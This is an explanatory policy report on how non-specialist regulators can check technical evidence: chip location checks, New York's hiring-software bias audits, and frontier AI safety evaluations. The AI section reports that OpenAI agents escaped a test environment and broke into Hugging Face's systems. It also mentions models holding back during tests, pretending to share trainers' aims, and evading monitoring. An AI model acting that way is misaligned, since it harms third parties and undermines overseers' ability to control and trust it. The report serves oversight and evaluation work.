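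The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a reply to a reference computer there would have to arrive in less than a millisecond to rule out a location across the border. Few ordinary internet connections are that fast. Servers in storage, or on networks kept offline for security, cannot reply. A chip could also be shipped away within days of passing, so an agency would have to repeat the check regularly.

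Renting reference computers costs much less than sending officers abroad, so delay checks could cover many more buyers than physical inspections do. They would also help a small agency decide which warehouses to visit.

### Objections and legal status

Chipmakers worry that mandatory checks would make their products less secure and harder to sell. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches or secret access into chips would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit. China's internet regulator had summoned the company a few days earlier over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American proposals to track chips. Customers may also hesitate to buy hardware that sends information to a foreign government.

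These objections are strongest against a system that can disable a chip remotely. A location check needs only a signed reply, not the power to disable the chip. It still adds software that an attacker could target, and buyers may fear that a government will later demand more control.

Nvidia has also argued that existing enforcement works. A spokesperson quoted in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) calls smuggling "a losing proposition" because Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems. The alleged buyers were apparently willing to spend billions of dollars anyway. In December 2025, Nvidia said it was developing software that could show customers where their chips are, but customers would choose whether to install it. A smuggler would have no reason to install it unless the seller made it a condition of purchase.

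Regular location reports could compromise privacy by revealing where a company keeps its computing equipment and when the equipment moves. If the same system spread to consumer graphics cards, it could be used to track individuals. A narrower design would cover only large data-centre chips. It would send the regulator only a yes or no for each permitted region and delete the timing data after the check, though buyers would still have to trust whoever ran the system.

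In May 2025, US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. According to EconoTimes, the Department of Commerce announced on 16 November 2026 that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence. The department can attach conditions to a licence, so it could require a buyer to let inspectors choose which machines to switch on, or to answer remote challenges.

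American officers have no police powers in a buyer's country and cannot force their way into a warehouse. But if the department cannot verify a foreign company, it can put the company on a public list that restricts its access to American goods. So if a company refuses to switch on a machine, an officer could report a failed verification without proving that the machine is fake.

The November rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. Smugglers might therefore order through an American company's foreign branch, where the licence conditions would not apply.

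## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, which makes it easier to escape. The city council passed the law in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The DCWP mostly deals with matters such as business licences, hidden fees and delivery workers' pay.

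New York City's law was the first to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Each audit produces a table of impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. Anyone can read the table without training in statistics. But the law sets no pass mark, and few employers have published a table.

### Which tools the law covers

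The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. A program that scores résumés is a typical example. DCWP's rules narrow the definition. Software counts only if the employer does one of three things with its score, ranking or other simplified output:

- relies on the output alone
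- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the software as well as on the software itself. Suppose two employers license the same résumé scorer. One interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores, so the law applies. The other shows the scores to its recruiters and tells them to give experience at least as much weight, so the law does not apply. Applicants would fill in the same form for both and could not tell which employer the law covered.

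### What employers must publish

An employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses and explain how to ask for an alternative process. The employer does not have to grant that request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it.

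The auditor must not have a financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the reform. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job posting, so an employer cannot work out in advance what a breach would cost.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often:

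*impact ratio* = *group's selection rate* / *highest selection rate of any group*

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex.

For tools that only give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a large disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 of them are men, it selects 6% of the women and 14% of the men. The ratio of those selection rates is 0.43, but the employer would publish 0.92.

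Local Law 144 allows an employer to keep using a tool after publishing a very low ratio, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Readers who want a pass mark usually use the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, under which federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb", so a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether there is discrimination.

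### What pooling hides

DCWP's rules let auditors combine data from different jobs, and from different employers that use the same tool. In the example below, an auditor combines data from two jobs.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75, for women |
| Job B | 10 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 0.71, for men |
| Both jobs pooled | 70 of 200 (35%) | 59 of 200 (29.5%) | 0.84, for women |

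Both jobs fall below four-fifths, but the pooled figure looks acceptable because the disparities run in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose a tool selects half of the applicants for job C and a tenth of those for job D, with equal rates for men and women in each job. If 150 men and 50 women apply for job C, while 50 men and 150 women apply for job D, the pooled selection rates are 40% for men and 20% for women, a ratio of 0.5.

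Auditors have a good reason to pool data, because ratios for small groups are unreliable. If a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, a group of ten will have fewer than four people selected about 17% of the time, which would put the group's ratio below 0.8 by luck alone. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some false alarms, but the audit may then provide no information about Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

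When auditors pool data across employers, a reader may learn very little about the employer that posted the audit. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington that seemed to include results from the same analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue. The rules may well permit this. But one employer may set a much higher cut-off score than another, and a shared table would not show what happened to each employer's applicants.

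### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and employers post their reports in different places. Some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

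About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and the researchers could not identify the source for the other 9%. One auditor used a random number generator to produce test applicants' scores. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate. These results may be unrelated to how the tool treats real people, and a vendor could in principle make its software score an auditor's invented applicants more evenly than real ones. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rules, says the law is meant to make employers account for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers".

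In 83% of audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. The ratio leaves these people out, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* more applicants of unknown background might all belong to that group, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

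Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and 50 other applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the women's rate would be higher than the men's. Across the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The researchers consider it unlikely that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. When they assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

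Even on the published figures, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Many audits can include a low ratio even when low ratios are rare, because each report contains many ratios. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the ratios in an earlier, smaller set of reports were above 0.8. That set had 386 ratios in 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 70% of the reports would still contain at least one low ratio. An official who failed every tool with even one low ratio would therefore fail most tools, probably including some fair ones.

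Some auditors and vendors added a verdict that the law does not require. One auditor reported whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when most applicants' backgrounds were unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Employers may also keep bad results private, which would make the published audits look better than audits as a whole.

### Employers that published nothing

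About two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black could find published results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). Wright and colleagues then had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

Nobody can calculate a violation rate from these numbers. The share of covered employers that met the duty to post an audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100%, if only those 18 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that investigators find no evidence of compliance but cannot say that anyone has broken the law.

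An employer might have published nothing because it doesn't use hiring software, or because it uses the software in a way the definition doesn't cover. It might also never have heard of the law, be waiting for an auditor, or have received an audit and decided to hide it. The students may also have missed some reports, since employers put them in obscure places and may send notices by email. An inspector looking at these employers' websites couldn't tell which ones were violating the law.

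To tell exempt employers from those breaking the law, an inspector would need to know how much weight recruiters give to the software's output. Only the employer has that information, and a manager could easily write a policy telling recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several. The employer is exempt if recruiters follow the policy, but if they are busy and keep interviewing whoever the software ranks highest, it is breaking the law while appearing to be exempt. Because no test takes place, the software does not need to recognise one as Volkswagen's did.

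Employers also have a financial reason to decide that the law does not apply. A single violation fined at the top rate of $1,500 a day would cost $547,500 over a year. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit with low ratios could help someone bring one. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish in good faith.

The city has a similar problem with its own software. A separate state audit found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

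### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt summarize the review in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

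DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The 17 potential violations might involve fewer than 17 companies, because one report can have several faults.

The agency had taken the 32 names from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. It was therefore inspecting employers that had already accepted that the law applied to them. The review could not have found an employer that used a covered tool but published no audit.

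Lack of expertise explains only part of the poor result. In June 2025, DCWP's then commissioner told the city council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But the agency also did not use the formal Enforcement Workbook it had for these reviews, or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had advised it on the rules.

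DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's public hotline, with complaints about hiring tools. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, so those complaints never reached DCWP, and told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Mayuga had told the council that DCWP had received few complaints, but the misrouted calls make that weak evidence of compliance. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about software they don't know about, and employers that consider themselves exempt don't notify them.

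### The agency's reply and what has happened since

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, closer work with the technology office, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found, although it said it might look at some.

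Sources disagree about whether DCWP can search for violators on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no such power, while the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but the agency rarely uses it. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the commissioner can issue subpoenas, so the agency probably has more power to investigate than it has used.

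Samuel Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. In May he told the council that DCWP had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, the most in its history (Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He listed recent cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees and employment agencies, but none under Local Law 144, and he did not mention the changes promised to the Comptroller.

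The agency has since shown more interest in AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November 2026, WilmerHale, a law firm that defends companies in such investigations, told clients to expect more complex cases from the agency's new Research and Analytics Division. It also told them to list any automated hiring tools they use.

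The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect employees. A council bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with an online complaint portal, according to Hoodline (2026). The portal could prevent misrouted calls, but applicants would still need to know that software had played a part in the decision.

### Checks that need only a calculator

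An inspector without statistical training could find many of the faults that Gerchick and colleagues describe. A short checklist for published audits might look like this:

| What to check | Warning sign | What Gerchick and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the number selected by the number who applied | The answer differs from the published rate | Errors of this kind in some audits |
| Look for ratios above 1 | The auditor did not compare against the group selected most often | At least one in 54% of audits |
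| Find the date when the employer first used the tool | No date, although the law requires one | No date found in 86% of audits |
| Look for a new audit each year | The latest audit is more than a year old | 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 |
| Compare unknown applicants with known ones | More unknown than known | Several audits |
| Find the auditor's name | No name | 3.4% of audits |

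A warning sign is a reason to ask the employer for an explanation. For example, an employer without a new audit may have stopped using the tool, and a ratio above 1 may only mean that the auditor left a very small group out of the comparison.

These checks leave less to an inspector's judgement than the Seattle food inspectors' checklist did, but they help only if inspectors carry them out. The agency could require inspectors to attach the completed form to each file so that a supervisor can see whether they used it.

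These checks test only the report. A dishonest auditor could invent a table in which every sum is correct, and pooled data would also pass. To detect either, the agency would need the applicant records behind a random sample of audits and someone who could recalculate the ratios for each job.

### The arguments of employers and critics

Employers can fairly say that the law requires them to account for software they did not build. Most license their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors have direct access to the vendor's training data or to how the software works. The law puts no duties on vendors. Mayuga acknowledged that "bias audit" was an undefined concept when the council passed the law. A company that publishes its audit results early and honestly also takes on a legal risk that competitors avoid by not publishing.

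Business groups also worry about overly broad definitions. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, argues on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that several new AI bills in the city could cover routine office software, and that the council should settle standards before enforcement begins. The testimony does not address Local Law 144, but a broader definition of hiring tools would raise the same objection. Regulations also commonly leave employers discretion over scope, since no agency can decide in advance how a rule applies to every company.

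Critics reply that the narrow definition resulted partly from industry lobbying, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite. The audits cover race and sex but not age, disability or pregnancy, and they test each tool in isolation, although applicants may pass through several. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place in a standard format. They also want old audits to stay online and audits to cover more groups.

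A public register would make published audits much easier to check, but it would expose employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt only if exempt employers also had to file something. The city could require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses software to score, rank or screen applicants, and how recruiters use the results. An employer that now stays silent would then have to risk making a false statement.

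Inspectors could check a random sample of these declarations against vendors' customer lists and the employers' hiring records. Suppose an employer declares that the score is a minor factor, but its records show that 48 of the 50 people it interviewed were among the software's top 50 out of 1,000 applicants. An inspector without technical training could count that overlap and would have good reason to ask how the employer chose whom to interview. The declaration might still be true, because recruiters could have reached nearly the same shortlist without looking at the scores if the software measures what they look for.

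## Frontier AI safety evaluations and the officials who must read them

Safety evaluations of frontier AI models, the most capable ones at any given time, usually end in a judgement such as "low risk", which rests on test scores, expert opinion and a long argument. An official can rarely check that judgement by recalculating a number, as they could by redoing the division in a New York bias audit. Companies also keep much of the evidence confidential, so the official may see little more than the conclusion.

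### From test scores to a risk rating

Evaluators usually begin by giving a model tasks. To find out whether it could speed up AI research, for example, they give it programming and research problems and score how many it solves. Specialists then judge what the scores mean in practice, because a model may do better with other tools or may have held back during the test. The evaluator or the company turns this judgement into a risk rating.

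Tasks become less useful once models can solve almost all of them, a problem researchers call saturation, because the scores no longer separate a capable model from a much more capable one. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this had happened to the best task-based tests of automated research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before.

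Other kinds of evidence can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, relied partly on an internal survey about how people used its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that the survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR (2026) would probably have rejected the report's "very low" risk rating on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An official who saw only the rating could not have known that the report's evidence didn't support it.

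The argument can also be long. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its section on misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that the company's safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 70% would put the chance that the safeguards fail at 30%, while a reader who takes it to mean 90% would put it at 10%, a threefold difference in the remaining risk.

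Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. Companies do not usually make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Enforcing a limit on a risk also requires measuring it, and researchers have no settled way to measure some AI risks, such as whether a powerful model would try to escape human control.

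### The laws and the people who enforce them

Three laws put safety evaluations, or summaries of them, in front of officials.

| Law | What large developers must do | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can sue |
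| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers, and the attorney general can sue |

Which models the AI Act and SB 53 cover depends partly on how much computation was used to train them. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. An official can apply these thresholds without understanding the model. But *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) points out that newer reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, have complicated the link between training computation and ability.

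The AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks. For general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises instead, the Act relies on the AI Office and a scientific panel of independent experts, who can warn the office about a dangerous model. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technologists.

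California's law does not require the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general to employ AI specialists. The emergency office deals mostly with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, but large developers must now send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, creates an office inside a department that supervises banks and insurers. That office will have to compete for staff with the companies it oversees.

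State officials enforcing SB 53 must decide whether a company broke the law, which is easier than deciding whether its model is safe. A company violates SB 53 if it fails to publish the required documents, departs from its own safety framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A lawyer can check whether a document exists, but deciding whether a company followed a technical framework, or whether its claim of "low risk" was false, would still take a specialist.

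Private evaluators supply much of that expertise. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic expects evaluators to understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. It also expects them to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. These requirements are stricter than those SB 53 sets for the offices that enforce it, but Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators.

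### Why the risk was low

Anthropic's August report raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

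The reason for a low rating affects what an official should do next. A car limited to 30 km/h is fairly safe even with poor brakes, but nobody should give it a bigger engine before testing them. Similarly, a rating that depends on limited capabilities may stop being true when the company trains a stronger model. An official who knew the reason would ask which new abilities would change the rating and how the company would notice them, while one who saw only "low risk" might assume the safeguards worked and pay less attention to them.

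The public version of the report also left out some examples of how Anthropic monitors its models. Jurkovic and colleagues saw those examples and concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful outside reader would have overestimated it.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they were judging the company's account of its monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the company's publication review.

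METR looked at the risk of automated research separately, with much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because the threshold is a level of capability that models should reach before they become dangerous. But an official who acts only on the risk rating would do nothing, even though the possible crossing is a reason to start asking questions.

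Greater access came with heavier redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond the exceptions noted in the text. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

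METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and to say whether the missing material affected METR's findings. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In Massachusetts, defendants received no such notice when a state laboratory withheld its records of failed breathalyzer calibrations. A non-specialist can use a notice like METR's because it shows what to ask for. The Commission has the power to demand the missing documents, but it would need someone who can interpret them.

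### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In 2026, autonomous AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that only one outside investigation took place. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and were limited to seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

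That is at most 18 person-days, or about two and a half for each question. Because the questions were fixed, an investigator who found something unexpected might have had no authority to pursue it. Without the model, the team also could not recreate the situation to test whether the agents would repeat their behavior or whether a proposed fix would stop it.

A company can have good reasons for such limits. A model that has just broken into another company's systems is risky to run, and its records may contain details that would help an attacker. Researchers can also answer a short list of questions sooner. But an official who hears only that independent researchers investigated the breach would probably assume the investigation was more thorough than it was.

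California did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Goyal and colleagues explain that SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", defined narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A break-in that injures nobody and begins during a test can therefore fall outside the law. Officials may then have no report to read, as with New York employers that consider themselves exempt.

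### Assurance levels, cards and grades

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) summarises what the levels would require of auditors.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited assurance, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
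| AAL-2 | Deep access for months, interviews with staff and less reliance on the company's statements | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Very high assurance, enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An official who doesn't understand the tests could still use the levels, for example to see that a six-day engagement could not reach AAL-2. But a level is easy to mistake for a safety score. If an AAL-2 audit finds serious danger in one model and an AAL-1 audit finds none in another, the first audit is better evidence, and the first model is more worrying despite its higher level. A label would be safer if it always showed the level and the finding together.

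Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. If the certificate for a rating like Anthropic's named the model and the capabilities that kept the risk low, an inspector could treat it as expired once a stronger model replaced the old one. Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit body to police the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation.

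Standard reporting forms are a more modest step. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, a voluntary checklist, lets evaluators show that they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not require access to a company's code, its development process or the people who built the system. In 2025 Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards", which record who carried out an evaluation, what it covered, what methods and access the evaluators had, and who reviewed the work. A few entries from such a card would already distinguish three of the evaluations above:

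| | Misalignment review by Jurkovic and colleagues | Research acceleration assessment by METR | Hugging Face investigation, as described by Goyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Extensive non-public data | Six days at OpenAI's offices, with no queries to the main model |
| Scope | One section of the report | How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic | Seven questions agreed in advance |
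| Company's control over publication | Could veto or redact, but did neither | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | Could redact non-public information |

The table does not show which evaluation was best. The misalignment review has the cleanest redaction record, perhaps because its reviewers had the least access and so had fewer secrets to remove. Ranking the three evaluations by redactions alone would therefore favor the company that gave its evaluators the least access.

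Letter grades are the easiest format to read, but they leave out the most information. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade among the companies it assessed, but no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. An official concerned with that danger would learn more from the grades for those plans than from the overall grades.

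Grades can work better when they measure one thing and have a fixed consequence. Bodkin and colleagues propose grading whether developers understand the research that AI does for them. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. An independent auditor would pick a piece of such work and question the people responsible, who could not use AI to answer. If they failed, that work would stop until they could explain it. An official would need only the grade and, after a failure, proof that the work had stopped. The examiner would still have to be an expert, and a team could understand its work and still build something dangerous.

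Some researchers doubt that a simple limit can capture the risk of automated research. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one of the 25 AI researchers interviewed warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger people have in mind.

Before adopting a reporting format, regulators should test whether non-specialists draw the right conclusions from it. An agency could give officials and specialists the same evaluation in two versions and ask whether the rating would still hold for a more capable model. Half of the officials would read a version in which the risk is low because the model lacks certain abilities, and the other half would read one in which the risk is low because the safeguards have stopped repeated attacks. The specialists should answer differently for the two versions. If the officials give the same answer for both, they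 are reading only the rating, and the format's extra detail is not helping them.

### AI tools that read the evidence

Officials could also have AI examine the evidence for them. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over many compliance tasks, such as running safety tests and writing reports, and they propose laws that take effect only once AI can do the tasks they require. Their example is a ban on exporting models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The ban would take effect once a tool could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models, miss at most 1% of dangerous ones and write a summary that people could easily interpret.

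A company that used an approved tool properly might face fewer inspections, or courts might presume it had complied unless someone showed otherwise. It would lose this protection if it gave the tool misleading information. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the law could come too late if dangerous models appeared before the tool. They also warn that someone could use the tool to train a model to be more dangerous, by rewarding the model whenever the tool raised an alarm.

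A 1% error rate is less reassuring when a company can try repeatedly. Suppose that a developer makes 100 slightly different versions of a dangerous model, and that the tool has an independent 1% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The tool would probably make similar judgements about similar models, so its errors would not be fully independent. But a determined company would look for weaknesses instead of making versions at random. The regulator should record every attempt so an inspector can see whether a pass came on the first try or the hundredth.

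Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turned parts of the AI Act into 43 automated pass-or-fail checks that run when a developer updates an AI system and while people use it. The checks found all the problems that a manual audit by lawyers and engineers had found in two systems, eight in an advisory chatbot and four in a program that writes marketing text. Auditing the chatbot with the checks took 18 hours of labour, compared with 72 by hand. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures that the software had flagged, so the software mostly saved the work of gathering evidence.

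Such checks work well for one of the chatbot's problems. Every week, its owner rebuilt the collection of documents it searched, without reassessing the system. After three rebuilds, the share of answers containing made-up information had risen from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The check compared the collection's hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, with the one recorded at the last assessment, and the two stopped matching at the first rebuild. An inspector can easily read that result, but it shows only that the documents changed, not whether the answers got worse.

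Other checks depend on what the company declares. For robustness, the share of attacks that a system withstands, the pass mark is

*pass mark* = the higher of *minimum* and (*claimed level* − *tolerated drop*).

Suppose the minimum is 80% and the tolerated drop is five percentage points. A company that claims 95% must score at least 90%, while a company that claims 85% needs only 80%. If both systems score 84%, only the company that claimed less passes, so companies have a reason to claim less. Paul and Nandy's software records all the numbers so that an assessor can dispute them, but the assessor would have to know what a reasonable claim is.

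Another check passes if the supplier of the underlying model has published a summary of its training data in a form that software can read. The check does not test whether the summary is true. Paul and Nandy themselves warn that a pass covers only the criteria in the code and could create misplaced confidence.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) identifies missing information as a major cause of false passes. A tool that never receives evidence of a violation will report that the system complies. Marino and Lane regard verifying information from untrusted suppliers as an unsolved problem, especially when the supplier will not let anyone see the original data. They also argue that when a tool labels a system non-compliant, it should identify the faulty dataset and the legal provision it breaks. This would also help a human inspector, who could then ask the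 company about a specific file.

### Who checks the tool

Paul and Nandy's result of 12 problems out of 12 is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if those 12 were typical of the faults in such systems, a tool that missed 22% of faults would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 12. The comparison also cannot reveal faults that both the software and the human auditors missed.

To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 1% of violations, a regulator would have to see it catch about 300 known violations without a miss. Specialists could plant ordinary violations, such as missing records, in test systems. This would be much harder for O'Keefe and Frazier's example, because nobody should build 300 models that help people engineer pathogens. A regulator would have to use harmless substitutes and accept less certainty.

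A tool should also come from someone other than the company it checks. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review costs little and can point out gaps in the argument. But Anthropic trained both Claude and the models being assessed, so the reviewer could share their blind spots. New Jersey's breathalyzer calibrations had a similar weakness, since Draeger, which made the device, also supplied both temperature probes.

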